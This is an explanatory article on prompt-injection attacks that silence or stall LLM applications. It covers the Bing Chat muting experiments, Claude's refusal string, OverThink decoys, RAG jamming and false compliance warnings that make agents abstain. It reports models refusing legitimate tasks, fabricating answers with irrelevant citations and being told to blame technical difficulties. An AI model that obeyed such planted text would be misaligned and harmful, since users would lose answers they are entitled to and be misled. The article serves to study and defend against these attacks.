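# Muting attacks: indirect prompt injection that silences LLM applications

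## What is a muting attack, and what other ways of denying service were described with it?

A muting attack makes an AI assistant return nothing useful to its user. The attacker plants text in something the assistant will read, and needs no access to the assistant or the user's computer. Suppose someone asks the assistant in their browser to summarise a long web page. The page's source code contains a paragraph that browsers don't display, addressed to any language model that reads it. The assistant reads this paragraph too, and its reply is blank or contains only a few links with no surrounding text. The user sees nothing to suggest that the page caused this.

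In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described and named this attack after trying it on Bing Chat, the assistant Microsoft had just added to its search engine. They also tried four other ways of denying service.

### How text on a page becomes an instruction

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers reserve a few special tokens, including the end-of-text token, which marks where a text ends and normally stops the model from generating more. In the original, narrow sense, a muting attack gets the model to emit this token where it doesn't belong. More broadly, the term covers any planted text that leaves the user without an answer, including text that provokes a refusal.

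Such attacks are possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a fetched web page as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares prompt injection, which exploits this lack of separation, to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a name or a search term. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user typing into the chat box, while in indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions or other manipulative text in content that a model will read while serving someone else.

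Two common designs let that third party get text to the model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a query and gives them to the model with the question, so anyone who can edit or add a document can insert text that the model may read. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their results and deciding what to do next, so any page, email or file that a tool returns can also contain an attacker's text. Greshake and colleagues list several delivery routes: a public page that the attacker pushes up the search rankings, an email to somebody whose assistant reads the inbox, a comment in a software package, and a snippet that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat without looking closely.

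Security specialists sort attacks by the property they break. Availability means that a system works for its legitimate users when they need it. An attack on availability is called denial of service, which includes slowing a service down or disabling part of it as well as stopping it. Integrity means that users can trust the output. An assistant that gives a false summary because it followed instructions in a page has lost its integrity, though it is still available. An injection that makes an assistant forward a user's emails to a stranger breaks privacy, even if its answers are all still prompt and correct.

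### The five experiments on Bing Chat

In spring 2023 Bing Chat combined GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with Microsoft's search engine. It wrote search queries, read the results and composed an answer with citations. In the Edge browser's sidebar, it could also read the page the user had open if the user had turned that feature on. Greshake and colleagues ran their tests in the sidebar by putting prompts into HTML comments in local files and then chatting with the assistant about those files. This kept the injections off the public web, where other people's assistants might have read them. It is also a realistic attack, since anyone who runs a website could do the same to its visitors.

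Two findings help explain why the experiments worked. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions), but it didn't block the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Once the model had read an injection, it also usually kept following it for the rest of the conversation, so the attack could affect more than the first question.

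The simplest technique was to give the model too much to do. The injected text instructed it to finish a long task, hidden from the user, before each answer. The instruction can be short because a few words can describe a loop that takes a long time to run. Bing Chat often timed out without answering. Slowing down a neural network had previously required "sponge examples", inputs that an attacker optimises to use as much computation as possible, but this technique needed only a sentence or two of ordinary English. Greshake and colleagues named it "time-consuming background tasks", and later slowdown attacks have built on the same idea.

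Muting grew out of reports on Twitter that Bing Chat could not repeat its end-of-text token, and could not finish a sentence if users asked for the token in the middle of it. The injection told the model to start every sentence with that token. Bing Chat then often returned its search results as links without any text. A second version of the prompt disguised the token to get past filters. The undisguised version also told the model to blame technical difficulties if the user asked about the interruptions.

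Attacks described as "inhibiting capabilities" target one function instead of the whole reply. In Bing Chat, the model decided when to call the search engine, so text telling it never to search could stop it from searching. This often worked, but not consistently. Another prompt under the same heading asked for short, uninformative answers and had the model claim that it could not do tasks such as summarising an article.

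The last two techniques let the search run but spoil it. To disrupt search queries, the injection had the model replace each letter of a query with a homoglyph, a character from another alphabet that looks the same. Bing Chat usually displayed its search terms, so a user would have seen a normal query while the search engine received near-gibberish. In one session, on 4 April 2023, only the digits "2023" were left unchanged, and the first source the assistant cited was a website about times and dates. Sometimes, especially in "Creative" mode, the model made up an answer to the original question and cited the irrelevant page as support.

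To disrupt search results, the injection had the model insert invisible characters into every word of the results and then answer only from the mangled text. This takes extra time, and it also led the model to make things up. When asked to summarise an article, the model could infer the subject from keywords in the article's web address, but if there were none, the summary could be fictional.

Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates, so these findings can be no more precise than "often" and "sometimes." They explain that success is hard to measure because a chat session keeps changing. A proper measurement would have to cover how often users' opening questions trigger the injection and how well its effect lasts through follow-up questions, across many generations, topics and wordings of the prompt. They left that to future work. They also had no control over Bing Chat's generation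 settings, so it is doubtful that the tests can be repeated exactly. They do report that the prompts were easy to write. Many worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left the spelling mistakes in to show this.

That is good evidence that the attacks were possible and took little effort against one product in the spring of 2023. It does not show how often a real user would have received a blank reply, and it cannot be generalized to the assistants of 2026, which use different models and filters.

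### How NIST regrouped the techniques

NIST included these experiments in its taxonomy, which security teams use as a common vocabulary. The January 2024 edition (NIST, 2024) listed muting as a separate technique. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues describe it only as an unnamed example under "disruptive output formatting", without its own code. They assign NISTAML.016 to all availability attacks by indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.017 to time-consuming background tasks.

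| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | NIST, January 2024 | Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consuming background tasks | Time-consuming background tasks | Time-consuming background tasks (NISTAML.017) |
| Muting | Muting | Disruptive output formatting |
| Inhibiting capabilities | Inhibiting capabilities | Inhibiting capabilities |
| Disrupting search queries | Disrupting input or output | Disruptive output formatting |
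| Disrupting search results | Disrupting input or output | No separate entry |

The new grouping is reasonable because muting prompts and homoglyph prompts both tell the model to write its output in a form that breaks a later step. Muting prompts break the reply, and homoglyph prompts break the search. However, the term "muting" does not appear in the current taxonomy, and the summary of the experiments differs from the original in two places.

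The first concerns the result of muting. Vassilev and colleagues write that the token forces the model "to return an empty output", but Bing Chat often returned links without text. The 2024 edition came closer to this, describing a search agent that returns without any generated text. The difference is small, but links still give the user something to open. The second concerns the homoglyphs. In both NIST editions, the model swaps them into retrieved text, so that later calls to other software fail. In the 2023 experiment, the model swapped them into its own search query, before retrieving anything. The attack NIST describes may well work, but Greshake and colleagues did not report testing it. They filled retrieved text with invisible characters instead.

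NIST has said that it plans to update the taxonomy every year. Its publication page names no successor to the March 2025 edition.

### Where availability shades into integrity

Some of the 2023 attacks are hard to classify. In one, Greshake and colleagues told Bing Chat to give no answers drawn from *The New York Times*. When asked for the day's headlines, it showed the newspaper among its links but left it out of the summary. When asked about the newspaper directly, it replied that the paper had lost its credibility, and in one session it supported this with an irrelevant article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. Greshake and colleagues class this attack as manipulated content, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise put the hiding of sources under integrity, though it could also be called denial of service because the user has lost access to a source.

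In the other case, the homoglyph trick broke a search, and the model made up an answer with an irrelevant citation. Greshake and colleagues count this as a loss of availability, although giving the user false information looks like a textbook loss of integrity. They argue in a footnote that the false answer was an unintended by-product of breaking the search.

So the attacker's aim decides the category, regardless of what the user sees. This rule works for someone who writes the attack and knows its purpose, but it is much less useful to an investigator who has only the transcript. Even the 2023 experiments do not follow it strictly. The prompt that switched off searching is classed as an attack on availability, even though it also told the model to make up answers and pretend they came from search results.

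NIST's definitions leave room for doubt as well. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform and to produce output that fits the attacker's objective. A blank reply meets that description if the attacker wanted a blank reply. Muting stands apart because it also fits their definition of an availability breakdown, a disruption of "timely and consistent access" to what the system produces. A practical test is whether the user got an answer to the question they asked. Blocking the newspaper still left the user with an answer, though a slanted one, while muting left them with none. The ruined search falls in between, because the user wanted an answer based on current sources and got something that only resembled one. Greshake and colleagues consider this kind of stealthy disruption more dangerous than an outright failure, which makes sense because a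 person who gets a blank reply knows to look elsewhere.

### Who loses, and who might want this

The immediate victim is usually the user. Direct prompt injection mostly sets a user against a provider, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that indirect injection often harms the user. How serious the harm is depends on what the assistant is for. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) warns of economic loss and even harm to public health if an attacker keeps a particular user's requests from being answered in finance or healthcare. When a model sorts mail or filters spam, nobody may be watching it. The provider can be a target too. An injection that multiplies computation uses up the service's resources and keeps the user waiting. Greshake and colleagues doubt that limits on chats or input length would solve this, because a looping instruction can be very short.

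Most of the injections now on the web seem to come from people defending their own pages or amusing themselves. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Disruption was the most common aim, with 8,894 cases, and protecting personal or copyrighted material accounted for 4,093, though one injection could count towards several aims. Site operators had added the text themselves in 78.4% of cases. The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk.

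Few of these are muting attacks in the strict sense. Of the 8,894 disruptive injections, 8,469 were meant to make the model produce rubbish, such as random numbers or endless repetition. But some come close. One template, with 1,181 copies on only five hosts, told the model to stop with an error. Another, with 326 copies, told any AI system reading the page that it had no permission to use the content. Whoever wrote these lines was probably thinking of scrapers, but an assistant that opens the page for an ordinary reader may read the same words.

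Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar mix in its data. Irrelevant output was the most common intent, at 28.6%. In another 8.1% of cases, the aim was to make an AI assistant refuse to process the page, which can be done by deliberately triggering the model's safety filters. One site had a hidden instruction to repeat the word "cabbage" five million times. Another, much more harmful, contained a "fork bomb", a command that copies itself until the computer running it has no resources left. Google's researchers scanned public pages and also found attempts to deter AI agents, along with pranks and search-engine manipulation, SecurityWeek reported.

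An injection meant to keep scrapers away only has to work while the page is being read, but an attacker who wants to deprive someone of their assistant would want it to last. Memory makes this possible, because many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues gave a mock assistant a simple store of notes and had an injection write part of itself into it. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes from their last conversation, which exposed it to the injection again. The injection only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but they warned that availability attacks would do more damage if combined with this kind of persistence.

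Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a 2024 post on a security blog, showed that combination in a commercial product. An injection in a document or web page made ChatGPT save a false memory that the user wanted every question answered with a notice that the service was under maintenance. Every new chat then produced the notice, even though the original document or page was no longer involved, and the wording suggested an outage at OpenAI. The only visible clue was a small "Memory updated" label at the moment of the attack. To recover, the user had to find and delete the false memory or turn the memory feature off. OpenAI had treated planted memories as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw, a judgement that Embrace The Red set out to contest.

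## How can injected text stop a response before it reaches the user?

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The model then reads that token along with everything before it to score the candidates for the next one. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the two ways this loop can end: the model produces its end-of-text token, or the reply reaches a length limit set by the developer. Many chat models also have a reserved end-of-turn token, which stops the loop just as the end-of-text token does.

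Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model has only four tokens to choose from. The table uses invented numbers. Each token's probability is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the four scores.

| First token | Score, clean page | Probability | Score, injected page | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 5 | 70.4% | 5 | 4.7% |
| "The" | 4 | 25.9% | 4 | 1.7% |
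| "It" | 2 | 3.5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| End-of-text token | −1 | 0.2% | 8 | 93.4% |

On the clean page, the software will probably pick "Paris", then perhaps a full stop, after which the end-of-text token becomes likely and the reply ends. On the injected page, the software picks the end-of-text token first about 93 times in 100, which leaves the reply empty. The score for "Paris" is the same on both pages, so the model could still answer the question, but the loop ends before it does.

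In the other seven cases, the reply starts normally. This may be why it helps to demand the token before every sentence, as the 2023 prompt did. If the first attempt fails, the model may still stop before the second sentence, so the user gets only a fragment.

### The reserved token and its printed name

A reserved token is a number inside the model, but developers also give it a printed name, which anyone can type on a web page. The tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, can either turn the typed name into the reserved token or break it into ordinary punctuation and letters.

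Current tokenizers differ in how they handle these names. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default when it finds one in a text, so the developer has to choose between the two treatments. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run open-weight models, converts the name into the reserved token unless the developer changes a setting.

Neither treatment ends the reply by itself, because the loop checks only the tokens that the model produces. A reserved token in the input might cause the model to misidentify where a document ends, but the attacker still has to get the model to produce one to end the reply. If the model copies the token's name in ordinary characters, the loop continues. The user could still lose the rest of the reply if a later program cuts the text where those characters appear.

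### Three places where a reply can disappear

First, injected text can make the model produce its stop token too early, as in the example. The application then receives an empty reply that seems to have ended normally. Such replies also occur without an attacker, so they are weak evidence of an attack. Gambhir's *Messages API & Stop Reasons*, a guide to building on Claude, includes a fix for empty replies that end normally after a tool call.

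The application's own code can also lose a reply. Developers can set extra strings that end generation, filter out text they don't want to display, or stop waiting after a time limit. The code may also mishandle a reply that ended abnormally. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a system that asks a model which checks to run on a document. If the model's response stops early, the system runs no checks and collects no evidence, yet its records can look as though the job finished.

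The last place where injected text can stop a response is an external safety classifier, a separate program that monitors the model's input and output and can cut off a reply. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) found an attack on this kind of classifier in a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. The worm's creators had put text about classified weapons documents above the malicious code, apparently so that a safety filter would stop an AI scanner from reporting on the file.

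Cohen gave the same file to several models through chat windows, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation. Every Claude setup blocked the response. Gemini's programming interface also blocked it, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported the malicious code. In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the model begin a correct analysis, noting the suspicious code and even the planted text, before the filter replaced it with a refusal. These results depend on how each service was configured in June 2026, but they show that a user can get no answer even when the model is able to analyze the file.

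The Bing Chat experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because the researchers saw only the chat window. They would have seen links without text whether the model had stopped at once, Microsoft's software had cut the reply at the token's printed name, or a filter had deleted the reply. The evidence is better for a later case, in which the provider had documented the trigger.

### Claude's refusal trigger string

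When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, it gave its classifiers a new way to end a response. If a classifier detected a possible policy violation while the reply was arriving, the service stopped the reply and returned a code meaning "refusal". The application might already have received a few words, but the service sent no explanation, so developers had to write their own.

Developers also needed a way to test their code without writing a request that broke the rules. A September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore supplied a fixed string that triggered a refusal when sent as a prompt. But the string also worked when it came from someone else. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places an attacker could put it, including documents in a RAG database, support tickets, tool outputs and shared chats. The string could also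 reveal that an application was running on Claude, since there was no reason for other companies' models to react to it.

One copy of the string could block a whole conversation. The model does not remember earlier turns, so a chat application normally resends the stored history with every new question. If that history contains the string, even a harmless question gets a refusal. Anthropic warned developers that refusals would continue until they removed or changed the turn that had caused the first one, so retrying with the same history would fail each time.

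Some website owners saw this as a way to keep AI out. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added the string to every page of the site. When asked about a test page, Claude's chat interface paused the conversation and displayed a notice that safety filters had flagged it. But the method was unreliable. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when marked up as computer code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one. cerement put the string on another personal site on 13 February, a couple of days after it began to circulate (*of agents and refusals*, 2026).

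### The agent on Wikipedia

The best-documented incident took place on Wikipedia in March 2026, when an AI agent built on Claude was editing articles under the name TomWikiAssist. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers noticed on 6 March that it was creating articles with AI, which the site's rules forbid. After the agent confirmed what it was, an editor posted the trigger string on its talk page, the public page where editors leave messages for an account. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

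In *The Refusal String Attack*, a 9 March post on its own blog, the agent clawtom describes a scheduled program that fetched the talk page. Each time, the session ended without an error message, which looked from the outside like a timeout or an ordinary bug. The logs recorded usage policy violations, but these suggested that the agent had done something wrong. The operator first removed Wikipedia from the agent's goals, which did not help. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then changed the code to replace the string before the model could read it, and cleared the saved context, which already contained the string from earlier runs.

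The Wikipedian's report supports much of this. An editor tried the string again about a week later, and it had no effect. The project's public code history also contained evidence that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. However, the agent's post is the only source for the twelve hours of debugging. Malwarebytes and Gizmodo also reported on the stop text, but both quote the agent's blog, so they are not fully independent sources.

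The agent called this "targeted interference", but the editors were stopping an unapproved bot on their own site, so whether it was an attack depends on one's point of view. For the operator, the result was the same as in a muting attack. A stranger edited a public page and the agent stopped working, even on later runs unrelated to Wikipedia.

There is less evidence for criminal use. Frichette lists the string as "seen in the wild" in malware and references a sample, but doesn't say whether it stopped anybody's analysis. Other malware authors have tried to influence AI scanners with ordinary language. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, studied 84 samples from four malware families and found that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Some of those techniques aim for a false "safe" verdict instead of silence,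 so the figure is not a success rate for muting. Since even the best techniques usually failed, an attacker would probably have valued a string designed to trigger a refusal every time.

### Was the string a flaw in Claude?

Frichette argues that it was not, because the string was a useful testing tool and the danger came from applications that put untrusted text into a prompt without safeguards. This argument has considerable merit. The string did what Anthropic had documented, and Anthropic had told developers to expect refusals and reset the conversation. A developer who ignored these instructions would have had trouble with genuine refusals too.

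But a web assistant exists to read untrusted text, so developers cannot avoid it. Anthropic's own products were also affected. Aphyr stopped the Claude chat interface, and Frichette found that the string worked on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic wrote the documentation but had not protected its own applications, so it was asking a lot of other developers to protect theirs. It could also have limited the test to a setting that only the developer controlled, so that a web page could not turn it on. "Integration risk" is a fair description of what happened to a badly written application, but letting a public string in any document end a response was a design flaw in the service and had little to do with the model's judgement.

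Anthropic seems to have fixed that flaw. Frichette reports that the string no longer triggered a refusal by May 2026, and that month's version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer includes it. But classifiers can still end a response, so text that looks dangerous enough may have the same effect, as it did in Cohen's tests. By November 2026, the service was also giving the application a category and a short explanation for each refusal, according to the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The service still delivers refusals as successful responses, and Anthropic warns that monitoring that counts only errors will miss them.

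### Stalling the response

Injected text can also keep the model working until the application times out. The Bing Chat prompts did this with a long hidden task. Newer models are easier to attack this way because they produce reasoning tokens, intermediate work that the user often doesn't see, before they answer. Harder problems usually need more of these tokens, so an attacker can delay the answer by planting a hard problem in a document.

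In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) turned this into a systematic attack. They choose a decoy problem, look for versions that make the model use more tokens, add instructions to solve it without mentioning it in the answer, and insert the result into a page or file that the model will read. The formal objective is to maximise the expected number of reasoning tokens while keeping the answer to the user's question about the same. The user gets a correct reply and has little reason to suspect anything.

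Reasoning models can use more tokens on problems that people find easier. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues also used Markov decision processes, problems about choosing a series of actions when the results are uncertain, which took an average of 14,932. These problems contain nothing harmful, so a safety filter is unlikely to flag them.

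Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on FreshQA, a set of factual questions; 46-fold on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension; and 12-fold on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. Decoys in images had a smaller effect, at most 2.7-fold. For coding agents, decoys planted in code, README files and "skills" (files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) produced increases of up to 17-fold.

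OverThink is therefore mainly an attack on cost and speed, designed to leave the answer intact. It becomes a muting attack when the application limits the number of tokens the model can generate. Suppose a question normally takes 500 reasoning tokens and a decoy multiplies this by 46, so the model would need 23,000 tokens before starting its answer. If the developer has set a limit of 16,000, the user gets nothing, but the tokens are still billed. Kumar and colleagues warn that users may have to pay for such "incomplete or empty responses". Without the limit, the reply would arrive late, and the reasoning would cost about $6.21 instead of 14 cents at the price Kumar and colleagues quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens.

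Agents are also vulnerable because they work in rounds of tool calls, which developers usually limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons* shows how an application can detect that an agent has reached its limit. An attacker who provokes useless tool calls can use up the allowance before the agent has done the user's task. Kumar and colleagues describe one such attack, OTora, which first triggers excessive tool calls and then adds text that prolongs the reasoning. Its weakness is that the attacker has to refine the text by repeatedly testing it on the live agent, whereas an OverThink decoy can be prepared on a different model. *CODE* (2026) applies the same idea to RAG, using planted documents whose contradictions prolong the model's reasoning.

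An attacker can also fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The security company ESET describes a software package whose main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up a scanner's context window before the scanner reached the malicious script.

### Suppressing the stop token

Over-generation attacks do the opposite of the original muting attack by keeping the model from producing its stop token, so it writes until it reaches the length limit. Manu and colleagues tested two automated ways of finding prompts that do this. The first, EOGen, starts with short sequences of three to seven English-like tokens, keeps the most successful, and recombines and alters them. A prompt earns one point for each token the model writes and loses two for each token of its own length. If the model stops early, the prompt also loses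 five points for every token remaining before the length limit, so the search strongly favours prompts that prevent the model from stopping.

EOGen's prompts made Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, produce an average of 1.39 times as many tokens as its context window holds. The second method, which trains another neural network to write the prompts, raised the average to 2.70. In 46% of its trials, Phi-3 was still generating text when it reached the budget.

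These numbers are weak evidence about indirect injection, because the attacker's prompt was the model's entire input. In most over-generation research, the attacker is also the user, and the victims are the provider, who pays for the computing, and other customers, who wait longer. A prompt of a few odd words might lose its effect when it is surrounded by the rest of a web page, a developer's instructions and another person's question. For someone whose assistant reads web pages, the more practical threat is a plain request to do something endless, and people have already put such requests on the web.

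### Stop and stall text on public pages

Khodayari and colleagues' survey found 1,023 injections, spread over 1,018 hosts, that told the model to return a fixed string indefinitely. In an April 2026 survey, Google found text that tried to lead AI readers to a second page, which sent an endless stream of text. That page could stall an agent even if its model ignored every instruction on it, because the program that fetches pages would still be waiting for it to finish loading.

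Most injected text of this kind probably fails. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections from the web. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the injection in up to 8% of trials. When the models could see more of the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Many injections may never reach a model. In the survey's main web archive, 55.5% of the injections that site operators had placed themselves were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. An assistant that reads only the page's text would not see them.

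## How can injected text make a model refuse legitimate work?

A refusal is less suspicious than an empty reply, which looks like a fault. Language models often tell users that they lack the information or that a request is unsafe, so one more refusal attracts little attention. It is also hard to disprove because, unlike a false statement, it gives the user nothing to check against another source.

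In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) suggest several people who might want to make a model refuse legitimate work. A business owner could keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, a person with a criminal record could block questions about it, and an employee could hide customers' complaints.

### Jamming a RAG database

Shafran and colleagues introduced jamming, adding a document to a RAG database so that the system declines to answer a particular query. Their attacker can add and edit one document, called the blocker document, and can query the system repeatedly. The attacker can't see the other documents and doesn't know which models the system uses, but must know the exact wording of the victim's question. An attacker could plausibly know this where people use the system to fill in standard questionnaires.

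The system finds documents using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. In most of these experiments it fetched five, so the blocker document had to make the model refuse despite the other four.

A blocker document has two parts. The first is a copy of the target query, which gets the document retrieved because the system looks for text similar to the query. The system fetched over 97% of blocker documents for their target queries and never fetched one for a different query, so someone testing it with other questions would notice nothing wrong.

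The second part makes the model decline. Shafran and colleagues tried to get it to give one of three reasons for refusing: that the documents don't contain enough information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. The simplest method was an instruction to ignore the other documents and reply with the refusal. They also had GPT-4 Turbo write passages that would lead the model to refuse. For a question about who owns a Las Vegas hotel, the passage described the ownership as complex and often undisclosed.

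The third method optimises the injected text by trial and error, starting with 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, queries the system with 32 different replacement tokens there, and keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to the target refusal. The search took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 queries (160 × 32). The resulting text is mostly gibberish, but it contains no instruction for a filter to find.

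Shafran and colleagues sampled 100 queries from each of two datasets, Natural Questions (answered from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (answered from web pages). They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and counted a query as jammed only if the system had answered it before they added the blocker document. Optimised documents jammed between 28% and 73% of queries, depending on the model, dataset and target refusal. The passages from GPT-4 Turbo jammed fewer, between 1% and 53%.

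The plain instruction jammed up to 90% of queries, but its success depended heavily on the excuse it gave for refusing. In one MS-MARCO test, Mistral-7B followed it for 49% of queries when the excuse was missing information and for 6% when the excuse was harm.

The replies could be quite convincing. When asked how many seasons the series *Goliath* had, Llama-2-7B replied that its documents covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons, and apologised.

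The attack did not transfer well. Shafran and colleagues tested documents optimised for the six small models on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the documents jammed at most 13% of queries. Documents optimised directly against three commercial models jammed 10% to 30%, but that test covered only ten queries. In 2024, an attacker therefore usually needed to send thousands of queries to the target system, which its operator might notice.

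### Invented risks and newer models

Later attacks avoid most of those queries by exploiting what models have learned to refuse. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted a request for something dangerous, such as bomb-making instructions, along with text that directed the model's attention to it. The model refused the planted request and left the user's question unanswered. On GPT-4, this attack, called MutedRAG, blocked 79% of questions in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from several articles, but only about 25% in the other two datasets.

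Newer models mostly ignore such crude text. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested several attacks on GPT-5.2, with 200 queries from each dataset. The paper's own method, TabooRAG, uses text that describes an invented risk related to the subject of the question, such as a court order that would make it unlawful to identify someone. The text contains no instructions.

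| Attack on GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MutedRAG | 5.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Optimised jamming from 2024 | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Refusal instruction inside a safety warning | 25.0% | 8.5% | 87.7% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

The document in the third row is more worrying than its low scores on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO suggest. Those scores are low largely because the system retrieved it for only 36% and 16% of queries, respectively. On HotpotQA, where the system always retrieved it, GPT-5.2 usually refused.

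The attacker has one model draft a TabooRAG document and revise it until it ranks near the top of a set of competing documents and makes a stand-in model refuse to answer. The attacker then plants the document without ever querying the target. Building one took an average of nine model calls, compared with 3,913 for the 2024 method.

These documents also transfer well between models. Those built against Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, blocked 83.3% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that companies train their models to refuse similar things. They found that the same documents tended to succeed or fail across nine models. When they ranked documents by their success on other model families, a document that blocked the target model ranked above one that did not about 80% of the time. This is good evidence of a shared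 weakness, but some documents may just be more believable to any model.

GPT-5.2 also wrote the documents and judged the replies, which could have inflated its own results. That is unlikely to fully explain them, because documents from five weaker writers still blocked 42% to 66% of Natural Questions queries. All the tests used databases built from public datasets, and Li and colleagues did not try the attack on a live service.

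An attacker can also stop a model from answering without making it openly refuse. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) optimised documents to produce "soft failures", fluent replies that never answer the question. A model asked about the origin of "Hotel California" might discuss the song at length and mention conflicting accounts without settling on one. Soft failures occurred on 80% to 98% of queries to two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, with open refusals below 15%. Those models are old, but the method deserves attention because a user would probably blame the database for the missing answer.

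### Setting off a safety classifier

The classifier that cut off Claude's analysis of the Shai-Hulud malware was triggered by text about weapons, but an attacker may not need anything so obvious. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* describes a search for short strings that make a safety classifier flag harmless requests as unsafe. The search starts with a harmful request, then replaces and deletes tokens until the text is short and no longer looks harmful but still triggers the classifier.

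Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, block over 97% of harmless requests. The search that found these strings needs access to the classifier's internal parameters. Strings found using only the models' responses blocked 51% to 87% of requests on Llama Guard 3 and under 16% on GPT-4o. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.7% of requests when used on GPT-4o.

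The delivery route also differs from indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts the string in the user's prompt template, which is stored text that an application adds to every request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The experiments did not test strings hidden in web pages. The strings would probably work less well there, because they were less effective with longer requests and when inserted at random positions.

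There is better evidence that text an agent fetches can stall safety models than that it can cause false positives. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), planted content made safety models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens while checking an agent's work.

### False warnings in an agent's files

An agent that refuses leaves a task undone, such as sending a report. This is difficult to measure because agents also fail for other reasons. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, pairs each user's task with an attacker's goal planted in the agent's data. One of its scores is the share of user tasks the agent still completes, which UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo* documentation describes as a measure of resistance to denial of service.

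But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent refused. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that was asked to pay a bill but couldn't, because the injection had overwritten the details it needed.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) comes closer to isolating refusal by leaving the original content in place and adding a false warning. The result is induced over-abstention, an agent's failure to do a legitimate task because injected text falsely says it should hold back. Xiao took 63 pairs of tasks from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that tests whether agents act and stop when they should. The software discarded the added text in 12 pairs before the agent could read it, which left 51 pairs.

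The warning announced an urgent compliance hold and forbade any action on the item. In the document-analysis tasks, it also said that it came from an unauthenticated outside inbox and that nobody had validated it. The official records still showed that the agent was free to proceed.

Xiao ran each agent with its normal prompt and again with a "caution-first" prompt, which told it to look for any sign of risk and stop if it found one. A task counted as induced over-abstention if the agent passed the clean version and failed the version with the warning.

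| Model | Normal prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 21.6% (11 of 51) | 64.7% (33 of 51) |
| gpt-5.4 | 27.5% (14 of 51) | 41.2% (21 of 51) |
| gemini-3-flash | 9.8% (5 of 51) | 86.3% (44 of 51) |

For gemini-3-flash, the false warning stopped 5 of 51 tasks (9.8%) with the normal prompt and 44 (86.3%) with the cautious one, which a developer might adopt to improve safety. Without the warning, the agent completed 96% of tasks under both prompts, so a developer who tested only clean tasks would not have noticed the problem.

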